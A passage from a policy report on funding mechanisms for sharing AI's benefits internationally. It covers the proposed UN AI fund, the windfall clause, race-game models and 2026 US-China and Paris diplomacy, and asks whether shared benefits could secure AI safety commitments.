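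The Trust's clearer job is a better explanation. Its endowment, once complete, would pay out about $34 million a year to keep gene banks running. According to Switzer and colleagues, a gene bank must meet performance targets before the Trust will promise to cover its essential costs permanently. Three had met them by 2023. But gene banks are also easier to fund than help for farmers in dozens of countries, so even this comparison can't fully separate the effect of a fund's design from the difficulty of its task.

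Comparing a fund with its own past can also help. The Multilateral Fund has kept the same kind of committee and the same method of sharing costs for over 30 years, yet its budget for 2027 to 2029 was reduced. A good design therefore doesn't prevent donors from becoming less generous.

### What can so few cases show?

The Green Climate Fund shows that equal board seats and ample money don't guarantee speed, and Gavi shows that a fund can deliver without a treaty. Because each case disproves a general rule, these conclusions don't require a large or representative sample.

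We can also follow the money through a single fund to see where a delay occurred. The Green Climate Fund, for example, had a long wait between approval and first payment, and COVAX signed its contract with Moderna late. This is often more useful than knowing that slow funds tend to share some feature.

But we can't use the cases to rank the six features by importance or to estimate how much a fund would gain by adding one. They provide especially little evidence on whether benefits can persuade states to accept limits. The main examples are the ozone treaty, which also had trade penalties; the nuclear treaty, which two superpowers backed; and the agreement with North Korea, which involved one unusually isolated government.

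### What designers can choose

A fund's designers have most control over how broad its goal is, how donors share the cost, what recipients must show before the next payment, and how many extra rules partners have to follow. They can't choose how many companies make the technology, whether donors will suffer if the problem gets worse, or whether outsiders can measure the results, as scientists did when they detected illegal CFC-11 in the air.

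Some circumstances that are fixed at first can change over time. The ozone treaty's trade ban gave reluctant governments a new reason to join, and Gavi's advance market commitment gave companies a reason to build more factory capacity. Both measures took years to arrange, so they would be of limited use in an emergency.

Designers can also choose a smaller problem. The Multilateral Fund dealt with one group of chemicals, and the Crop Trust pays for gene banks while leaving most of farming to others. A climate fund that paid only for efficient cold stores could probably compare projects by cost and approve them faster than the Green Climate Fund does. But it would do nothing for a town that needs flood defences, and governments created the Green Climate Fund partly to help such places.

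## What AI benefits could be shared, and what funds for this exist?

The designers of an AI fund would first have to decide what to share. Dennis and colleagues sort the options into three groups: resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and money earned from AI. For example, a fund could give a university chips, a nurse a medical chatbot, or a government money for roads. The groups differ in who gains, what they cost the giver, and how easily the giver can take them back.

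| What is shared | Who gains first | Main cost to the giver | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources: cloud computing | Local developers | Computing time it could have used or sold | Yes, almost at once |
| Resources: chips, training and data | Local developers and universities | Money, and perhaps part of its technical lead | Hardly, once delivered |
| Access through a company's service | People with a device and an internet connection | Running the model | Yes, almost at once |
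| Access to a model's weights | People with computers powerful enough to run it | Lost sales, and control over misuse | No |
| Money | Whoever the recipient chooses | The full amount | Only future payments |

### Chips, skills and data

Computing power is the most flexible resource to share, because the same chips can train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application. Several governments could build a data centre together and let researchers apply for time on it, as European governments do with particle accelerators at CERN. Donors could also pay part of a developer's cloud computing bill. This option suits cautious donors because a cloud provider can cut off a customer and can try to check whether anyone is training a dangerous model.

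A government that wants to be independent would rather own the chips. But it would then have to pay for electricity, cooling and repairs, and the chips would be out of date within about five years. It might also still be subject to foreign control. Dennis and colleagues discuss research into chips with built-in limits on their use, which could let suppliers keep some control after a sale.

A researcher's training can't be taken back, but the researcher may move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 figure that only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India had stayed there. If a scholarship recipient moves to California, the scholarship mostly benefits a Californian company, so a training programme may also need to fund research jobs in the recipient's home country.

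Data is often the cheapest resource to share because any number of people can use it at once. Aya, a project run by the Canadian company Cohere, collected text in dozens of languages that most AI models handle badly, and anyone can use the text.

Each of these resources is much less useful without the others. If a donor gives a university $5 million of chips, but the university has only two people who can train a model and loses power every afternoon, the chips will mostly sit idle. The donor could also pay for engineers and a generator, but would then face the Green Climate Fund's problem of deciding which expenses are part of its own job and which are ordinary development.

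### Access to finished systems

Most people will use AI without building any, so access to AI services can help many more people than chips can. In January 2025 the paid version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. No leading AI company charged less in poorer countries at the time, but in August 2025 OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, a little under $5. Such a discount costs a company little if few people in the country would have paid the full price, though customers elsewhere may try to get it by hiding their location.

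Governments can also subsidise access, and may want to if it helps their own companies. The US Export-Import Bank, for example, lends to foreign buyers of American goods. Between January 2020 and September 2023 it approved only a small amount, nearly $8 million, for purchases of American AI.

An AI company can close a customer's account in seconds. This reassures governments that worry about misuse, but it is a risk for a hospital that depends on the service. Some buyers also want to be able to cut off the service themselves. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said in November 2026 that governments should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of sale, allAfrica reported.

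A company that releases a model's weights gives up this control permanently. Users no longer depend on the company, but they must own or rent computers to run the model.

### Money and the windfall clause

Money is the best thing to share with a country that needs clean water more than it needs AI. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid. They already have the tax offices and aid agencies to do this, but they aren't always willing. Only five of 31 rich countries gave more than the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

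An international body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Its income would grow as AI became more profitable, which may be when poor countries most need help. But large technology companies usually pay 1% or less of their share price in dividends each year, so $10 billion of shares might bring in only $100 million a year.

Any such scheme also needs a rule for dividing the money. Suppose $1 billion goes to two countries, one with a million people and the other with 99 million. If each country gets half, the small one receives $500 per person and the large one about $5. If the money is divided by population, both receive $10 per person, which gives the small country only $10 million in total.

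In 2019, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The threshold could be a share of the world's economic output, which is now roughly $120 trillion a year. For example, a company might promise 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. It would then owe $60 billion on a profit of $1.5 trillion. No company has ever come close to that threshold, and one that earned $100 billion would owe nothing.

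A company might agree because the promise improves its reputation and will probably never cost it anything. If its directors see a 1% chance of owing $60 billion, the expected cost is $600 million, and that cost rises as extreme profits become more likely. The promise is also hardest to enforce when the most money is owed, because a company that earned $1.5 trillion could afford many lawyers and would have a lot of influence over governments. A binding contract would help, but shareholders might object that the directors had no right to sign it.

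OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and would have given anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit could do better if profits are large but much worse if they are extreme, which is the case a windfall clause is meant for. The change also shows that a company can renegotiate such a promise before it has to pay.

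### Sharing without spreading dangerous abilities

A framework by Adan and colleagues, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance group in December 2025, combines three aims. Two of them, redistributing AI's economic gains and transferring technology and skills, largely overlap with the three groups above. The third is non-proliferation, or stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

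The second and third aims can conflict. A biology model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Treating non-proliferation as part of benefit-sharing makes this conflict harder to ignore and favours some kinds of sharing over others. A model that recognises diseases in cassava leaves is safe to give to anyone. For a frontier model, a company might offer access through a service it monitors but keep the weights private.

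If these aims are combined, though, governments in poorer countries may suspect that richer ones will call a technology dangerous when they simply don't want to share it, as some did when restrictions on uranium enrichment were proposed. They would find the framework more convincing if someone independent decided which capabilities were too dangerous.

### Would the market do this anyway?

If companies want customers everywhere, a fund might pay for access to AI that they were about to provide anyway. A good deal of evidence supports this view. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Chinese companies now release many of the best free models. The price of any given level of ability has also fallen quickly.

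Price is still a barrier for some uses. In early 2025 it cost about $18 to send a million tokens (pieces of words) to a leading model and get a million back. That was 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia, measured by GDP per person. A 90% price cut would lower these shares to about 1% and 2%. But an AI agent that works for hours uses far more tokens than a conversation, so chatting may become almost free while the most valuable uses stay expensive.

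The market is also slow to reach people who have little to spend. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Companies have less reason to improve a model's performance in a language whose speakers are mostly poor. They or their governments may also decide that a model is too dangerous to sell abroad.

Gavi seems to have made the most difference where governments weren't already buying the vaccines it funded. By the same logic, a fund that bought chatbot subscriptions for office workers in Nairobi would mostly save them money. It would probably achieve more by paying for internet connections in rural clinics, or for recording languages that no company has recorded.

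### The UN's proposed fund

The idea of a UN fund for AI comes from an expert advisory body that Guterres set up. In September 2024 the body recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", because no existing fund was large enough or had the right remit. Governments asked for financing options that month, and the United Nations published them in July 2025.

The report proposed three mechanisms. The first was a voluntary fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The second was a platform where existing funders could share plans and avoid paying for the same work twice. The third would match gifts of computing time, training or data with countries that could use them.

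The fund would start with countries that have almost no capacity to use AI, where electricity is unreliable, experts are very few and there is no working national plan. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Over two to four years, the fund would help such countries reach the next level, where a country has some computing power at a university or ministry and is trying out AI in hospitals, schools or farming. The fund would close once it had met its goals. Its aim is more definite than that of the Vienna fund for science and technology, though "capacity" is still hard to measure.

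The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If $3 billion were divided equally among them, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million a year over four years. The yearly figure is almost 200 times what Turkey gave the UN Technology Bank per country. The fund could help a small country considerably if the money arrived, but it could not build a frontier AI industry anywhere. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that the computing for a single training run might cost $1 billion by 2027.

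One of several United Nations ideas for raising the money is for large technology companies to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Companies with $2 trillion of transactions a year would together give between $200 million and $1 billion. The UN report points to the levy on airline tickets, which it credits with raising over $2.5 billion for Unitaid. But that levy is compulsory, whereas technology companies could leave the proposed scheme whenever they liked, so the scheme is more like the Digital Solidarity Fund's optional charge.

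The report also suggests selling bonds backed by donors' pledges, as Gavi does. But 15-year pledges are poorly suited to buying chips, because donors would still be paying for them ten years after they became obsolete. Creditors could also cancel some of a country's debt if the country spent the same amount on AI. This frees up money only if the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If not, the AI spending is an added expense.

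The $3 billion that Guterres requested in February 2026 is the top of the UN report's range. He told the summit in New Delhi that this was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN India. That is true of Amazon or Apple, for example, but the comparison shows only that somebody could afford to pay. In July he said that he would soon present recommendations for the fund and that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a network to exchange AI training and expertise (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). The network has moved faster than the fund, probably because nominating a centre costs a government very little.

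The most recent opportunity to raise money was a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Its organisers did not plan to negotiate an agreement but expected pledges, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the summit, Guterres mainly called for talks on managing AI's risks. No government or company appears to have pledged anything to the fund.

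Governments are interested in AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's main debate in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that week that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Although he was talking about rules rather than aid, the United States seems unlikely to be an early donor to a UN fund.

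The UN wants to raise $3 billion in a few years, which is a lot for a new fund. The Multilateral Fund has paid out $3.9 billion since 1991, so the UN's target is about three quarters of that total, or rather less after inflation. The target is very small compared with the AI industry's spending. Meta alone plans to spend up to $145 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, mostly for AI, according to Fortune, and at that rate it would spend $3 billion in about eight days.

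### What other programmes offer

Several governments, banks and foundations have announced programmes of their own. Most of the money has been promised but not yet provided. None of the programmes is known to require recipients to limit risky AI development.

| Programme | What it offers | State of the money | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | Grants for basic AI capacity | $3 billion target, no known pledges | None proposed beyond the terms of each project |
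| Current AI | Grants for open data and tools | $400 million promised, amount paid unclear | None for governments |
| African Development Bank and UNDP | Investment in African AI | $10 billion goal, mostly still to raise | None known |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation and training led by China | No clear budget | No known binding limits |
| American AI Exports Program | Packages of American chips, models and software | Sales, with government loans and guarantees available | Security and export rules, but no limits on AI development |

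Current AI is a partnership that France, several foundations and companies including Google launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It began with $400 million toward a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. It funds things that anyone can use, such as open datasets and software. These help small countries that could not afford to build them, but a country has no reason to accept conditions in return for something it can download anyway.

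An African summit announced a $60 billion AI fund in 2025. In October 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative, starting with five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026). A month later, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a separate $10 billion fund as part of a $50 billion plan (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026).

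Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because they are all goals and may include money expected from the same investors. The United Nations noted in 2025 that several AI funding announcements gave no source for the money. Even if the $60 billion fund covered every African country, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the funds announced so far.

The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September 2026 to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). This is a firmer promise than one that depends on a legislature's vote, because the foundation can pay from its own endowment.

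China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It launched a year later with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). Joining gives a government a place in discussions and perhaps training or technology, but it is too early to say how much help members will get. Chinese companies' free models may matter more, because people in any country can use them whether or not their government joins.

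The United States is mostly offering to sell AI. In 2024, it and several large companies pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI. In July 2025, President Trump instead issued an order asking groups of companies to put together packages that include chips, data systems, models and applications. The government helps them find foreign buyers and can offer loans or guarantees. Sellers must protect the systems against theft and cyberattack and follow US export rules. These requirements protect American technology but do little to stop a buyer from using AI recklessly.

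Such sales can still help the buyer. A loan might let a government modernise its tax office years before it could pay in cash. But the poorest countries are the least able to repay, and sellers will look first for customers who can repay.

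## Could shared AI benefits buy safety commitments?

Governments and companies have so far asked for very little restraint in return for the AI programmes they have announced. A safety bargain would require much more, and its cost would depend on which countries were asked to accept it. Shared benefits could probably persuade many countries that only use AI to accept safety rules, at a moderate cost. They are unlikely to persuade China to stop building frontier AI unless the United States accepts similar limits.

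### What each country would give up

In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named the United States and China as the main frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. Most other countries use AI but have no realistic plan to build the most advanced systems.

| Recipient | What it would give up | What might compensate it | Main difficulty |
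|---|---|---|---|
| A rival frontier power, such as China | Its chance of taking the lead, and perhaps military advantages | Matching limits on the leader, security guarantees, a say over the leader's AI | It may not trust the leader |
| A country that could build frontier AI later, such as the United Arab Emirates | The option of building its own | Advanced chips, access to leading models, a place in a joint project | Paying it may encourage others to start programmes |
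| A country that only uses AI | The freedom to host unregulated data centres, and the cost of enforcing rules | Money, training, cheaper access, help with testing AI | It has little restraint to sell |

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay written from the American government's point of view, separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between countries roughly as it was, while power-sharing changes it, for example by giving another government a vote on how the United States uses its most advanced models. According to the essay, benefits alone would probably not persuade China to give up its most advanced AI work, because China would be left with very little if the United States later broke the agreement. China might even attack American data centres to avoid ending up in that position.

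Countries that could eventually build frontier AI have more bargaining power than their current models suggest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, China would catch up in about six months. If both paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A long halt therefore needs these other countries to take part, and they know it. But if the United Arab Emirates were paid a large sum to abandon a frontier programme, other rich countries might start programmes just to be paid to stop.

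A country that only uses AI can still undermine an agreement by letting foreign companies build data centres there and train models without supervision. Belfield compares such places to tax havens. Most poor countries lack the electricity for this, so a payer could end up rewarding them for not doing something they could never have done, as happened with many members of the nuclear treaty. That may be acceptable if the payment does some good in its own right.

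### What the proposals offer

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, who had helped devise the windfall clause, proposed "Chips for Peace". A coalition of countries, probably led by the United States, would regulate frontier AI at home and work together to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would share AI's benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation" (quoted in *Sharing the AI Windfall*), much as the ozone treaty promised to pay incremental costs. This would suit a country whose main burden is paying inspectors and turning away a few investors, but a country that gives up a frontier programme loses far more than the cost of regulation.

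*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests using benefits to recruit members for a coalition like O'Keefe's, and to protect the American lead so that American developers have time to slow down and work on safety. To protect its lead, the United States might, for example, give rivals AI systems mainly useful for defence if they stopped certain risky work and did not steal American model weights. It might also offer Taiwan more military protection in return for a secure supply of chips. Using benefits this way would be much harder to negotiate with China, because China would be helping the United States stay ahead.

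Belfield's proposed agency would set safety standards, inspect large data centres, and help countries get computing power and skills. Under a supporting "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that make the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment for producing them, would stop exporting large quantities to any country that the agency found was breaking its standards. These chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so phones, cars and ordinary computers would not be affected. The benefit to a country that complied would mostly be permission to buy chips. It would still have to pay for them, so the arrangement would help a rich country like Saudi Arabia much more than a poor one like Malawi.

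*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, proposes a conditional treaty that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Public AI safety institutes would examine each model during development, and governments would have to pause the work if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The review considers three incentives for joining: a joint research laboratory, benefit-sharing with countries not at the frontier, and trade. It describes the last two as the most promising, but its recommended treaty provisions include neither. The trade incentive comes from a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, under which countries with certified safety rules would restrict trade in AI products with countries that lacked them. This would work much like the ozone treaty's trade ban.

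Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a halt that could last for decades. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Countries could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead, and could encourage other countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that still refused would face sanctions.

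Benefits play a small part in this plan because it assumes governments will join mainly out of fear. If leaders come to believe there is even a 10% chance of human extinction, they won't need much compensation for avoiding it. If they don't believe this, access to data centres would be a poor substitute for what they would lose under the draft. The United States would give up its lead, and both countries would forgo a great deal of economic growth.

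### How a share could slow a race

The argument for sharing with a rival comes from models of technology races. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by taking less care. How much care a team takes depends partly on its "enmity", or how much it minds another team winning. A team that would be equally happy with a rival's safe success has no reason to cut corners, but one that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster will accept much more risk.

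Promising the loser a share of the benefits makes losing less harmful and, because the winner has to give up that share, makes winning less valuable. A country then gains less by rushing, while the risk of an accident stays the same.

For example, suppose countries A and B are competing for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, or both rush, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has an 80% chance. But if the winner rushed, there is a 20% chance that its AI causes a disaster and both countries get nothing. The table shows what A gets on average, both when the loser gets nothing and when the winner gives the loser 40.

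| | A's average result with no share | A's average result with a share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| Only A rushes | 64 | 46.4 |
| Only B rushes | 20 | 37.6 |
| Both rush | 40 | 40 |

With no share, A does better by rushing, whether B is careful (64 against 50) or rushes (40 against 20). The same is true of B, so both rush and get 40, although both would get 50 if both were careful. With a share of 40, A does best by being careful if B is careful. If only A rushed, it would expect 46.4 (0.8 × 0.8 × 60 from winning safely plus 0.2 × 40 from losing), which is less than the 50 it would expect if both were careful.

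The share alone doesn't guarantee that both countries will be careful, because A should still rush if it expects B to. The two countries need a way to check on each other as well as a promise to share. In this example, a share of at least 32 gives each country a reason to stay careful if the other does, and a share of at least 46 makes care the better choice whatever the other does.

These shares are large. If leading in AI were worth 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year, a 32% share would be $384 billion a year, more than all the aid that rich countries give.

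The share needed falls quickly as rushing becomes more dangerous. If the chance of disaster were 30% instead of 20%, a share of 17 would be enough to keep two careful countries from rushing. Above 37.5%, they would need no share, only confidence that the other was being careful too. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both countries. Whether the two governments agree depends a good deal on how dangerous they think a race is, so evidence about the risks may do more than money to bring about a deal.

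### How sharing could speed a race up

But when Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled races between countries to build risky technologies, they found that sharing technology can intensify a race by bringing the laggard closer to the leader.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Suppose an untested model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and each month of testing lowers this by 3 percentage points, to 2% after six months. An American developer could test its model for the full six months and still finish first, even if its Chinese rival did no testing.

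Now suppose the United States shares technology that saves the Chinese developer three months. The American lead shrinks to four months. If the American developer is afraid of losing, it may stop testing after about four months, when the chance of a disaster is still 8%, about four times as high as it would have been without sharing. The Chinese developer also has a new reason to skip its own tests, since skipping them might now be enough to win.

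The two models are compatible because they describe different kinds of sharing. A promise to divide the proceeds after the race makes losing less painful, whereas sharing chips, training methods or model weights helps the trailing country while the race is still on. Medicines and other finished products do little to help either country's developers. Money is riskier to share, because a government can spend it on chips. Even access to a leading AI model could help a rival's programmers build the next one.

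Methods for testing AI are the best thing to share with a rival. In the example, if better methods cut the time for full testing from six months to three, a four-month lead would be long enough to complete it. Some testing methods might also help a developer make its models more capable, but sharing them is less risky than sharing the models themselves.

### Why either side might break the deal

A promise to share is useful only if the other side believes it. In the race between A and B, a share of 40 that the winner has a 50% chance of delivering is worth 20 on average, which is too little to stop either country from rushing.

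The leader has less reason to pay as it gets further ahead. Suppose it has promised to pay a rival $50 billion a year not to train frontier models. At first, breaking the promise would cost the leader $60 billion a year in lost trade and goodwill, so it pays. Ten years later, its AI can make most of what it used to import, and breaking the promise would cost only $20 billion a year. The leader could then save a net $30 billion a year by stopping the payments, and the rival would be too far behind to do much about it.

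A rival that expects this will want its money in advance, but once paid, it may start training again. The 1994 agreement with North Korea had a similar problem.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses several remedies. The two sides could take small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt its programme without dismantling it. They could also agree on penalties in advance, or each leave something valuable with a third party. These remedies are most useful while the two countries still need each other. The essay warns that a country with extremely advanced AI might be able to break almost any promise with little harm to itself. If other governments merely expected this, they might refuse a deal that would have been good for everyone.

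Making the steps easier to reverse would better protect China if the United States stopped paying, but it would also give the United States less for its money, because China could restart its programme more easily.

Finke reaches a similar view about what would make the great powers keep an agreement. Unless signatories can physically stop each other's AI development, their main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to their reputation. A good reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, and Finke thinks this is uncertain.

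Governments will also want a legal way out. Finke suggests that a country should be able to leave in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. The notice period would be shorter than those in about 70% of the 86 international agreements compared in an earlier study. Such short notice would make large advance payments unwise, because a country that received five years' money at the start could leave after four months and keep most of it.

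Inspections can deal with only part of this. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Frontier training takes thousands of these chips, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing if a country resumed it. But they cannot find out whether the leader will still be paying in ten years.

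The leader could make its promise more believable by giving its rival some leverage. Finke mentions proposals in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding the key. A country that stopped paying would then risk having its infrastructure shut down, however advanced its AI was. But each government would have to let a foreign rival switch off data centres that its economy depended on, and it might reasonably fear that the rival would do so during an unrelated dispute.

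### Coercion and dependence

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use shared benefits to push weaker ones into decisions against their own interests. A government whose hospitals relied on a donated AI service, for example, might find it hard to vote against the donor at the UN.

A safety agreement could limit its conditions to safety and state them in advance. This would probably reduce the pressure on recipients, but a donor could still cite safety to justify a decision it had made for other reasons. Having several suppliers would help more. A country is harder to bully if it can turn to a Chinese company when an American one threatens to leave, though it could also avoid legitimate safety rules by switching suppliers.

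Belfield accepts that a Secure Chips Agreement could seem as unfair as the nuclear treaty, which lets some countries have what it forbids to others. Large buyers of chips, such as Saudi Arabia, might resent it. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict chip sales around the world, and an agreement would at least give countries a way to qualify. This is a good answer for countries that can't buy the chips now, but those that can would have to meet an extra condition and get nothing new in return.

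In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make a broader criticism on behalf of the "Global Majority", the countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live. They expect benefit-sharing to strengthen the United States and China, because recipients will have to choose one of them as a supplier and will have little influence over it. They point out that countries that supply genetic material for medical research have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products.

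They suggest that countries with some bargaining power should make demands of their own. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, so the company had good reason to listen. India might get a better deal this way, but it is less clear why India would share that deal with Malawi or Nepal.

Dependence on the donor is hard to avoid because the donor must be able to withdraw a benefit to enforce a safety bargain. Otherwise, the recipient could keep the benefit and ignore the rules. Advanced chips partly solve this problem. A country that broke the rules could keep running its hospitals on the chips it had already bought, but it would not receive the next generation, and within a few years it could no longer compete at the frontier. Chips offer less protection from dependence if a government or company can remotely disable them after selling them, a security feature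 that Belfield discusses.

### Could sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

An AI system shared with a friendly government may end up with criminals or a hostile state, or the government may break the agreement. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to reduce these risks. The United States could share models that do one job, such as managing a supply chain, or general models that are one to three generations old. It could also monitor how people use the models, filter their answers, limit their speed and cut off access.

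Each of these precautions also makes the offer less attractive. An old model with strict filters may be no better than one anyone can download, and no government will accept inspections in exchange for that. If AI becomes so dangerous that companies stop selling their best models to the public, supervised access to an older model would be worth more, because that model might still be better than anything on the market.

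The conflict is usually small for countries that only use AI, because little of what they need is dangerous. It is worst for a rival frontier power, which seeks the capabilities the leader most wants to keep to itself.

### Would the sums matter to a great power?

The $3 billion that Guterres wants for the UN's AI fund is about 0.015% of China's annual economic output of roughly $20 trillion, so even if China received all of it, the sum would be too small to affect its AI policy. A cash offer big enough to matter would be in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress would be very unlikely to vote to send China that much.

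This is a strong objection to paying a great power, but a bargain between great powers doesn't have to involve payment. In most arms control treaties, each side's main reward is that the other side also accepts limits. The United States could offer to limit its own training runs and to let China check that it does, and both would be worth far more to China than money. It could also relax its controls on chips, although that would bring China closer to the frontier.

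The objection is much weaker for smaller countries. A country that uses AI but doesn't build it would bear a small cost, perhaps a regulator's salaries and a few lost investments, so by Barrett's reasoning a small payment could persuade it to make safety commitments. Even the $8 million a year that the UN's fund could give each vulnerable country might be enough.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments often discussed AI safety in 2026 but did not negotiate a bargain of this kind. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI. Their governments had not held one for two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models" (quoted in Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After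 Trump Visit*). Neither country needs to offer the other benefits in return for pursuing this aim, since both would suffer if terrorists or criminals got hold of a dangerous model.

China and the United States held their first talks on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, and mentions no plan to share the benefits. In mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds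 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States and China to bargain over. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they were friendly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Offering China chips in return for safety commitments would give it a reason to accept inspections. It would also mean sharing the resource most likely to speed up a race, so the United States would want the inspections to start before the chips arrived.

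France has taken a different approach. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The governments included France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. The text (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits developers to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, including during training. It includes no fund or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

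In a video message to the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the declaration, and that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets, allAfrica reported. This would work like the ozone treaty's trade ban, but would put pressure on companies first and then on their governments. The idea is plausible, since the EU already keeps AI systems that break its AI Act off its market.

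Like the ozone ban, restricting market access would need many countries to take part. The first nine signatories make up roughly an eighth of the world economy, whereas the ozone treaty covered two thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals from the start. A company might give up an eighth of its market to avoid a costly rule, but probably not half. Restricting market access also gives governments no leverage over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

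The Bridgetown summit ended with a call for governments to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. For countries that only use AI, this support is the closest thing to a safety bargain now under discussion. For example, a country could get help with testing AI in its own languages, and would then be better able to enforce the rules it had accepted. Guterres linked the support to his proposed AI fund.

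## How would a fund attached to an AI safety agreement be built?

A fund's designers would first have to settle which safety rules countries would need help to follow. Governments have not yet said, so nobody could budget for the support discussed at Bridgetown. Belfield groups the rules that were emerging in 2024 into four duties for companies: to tell the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and share the results of safety tests. Few poorer countries have a company that trains frontier models, so the duty to report data centres and computing jobs would be the main one to affect them at first. These countries could also agree to report serious AI accidents and to test AI systems before hospitals and ministries use them.

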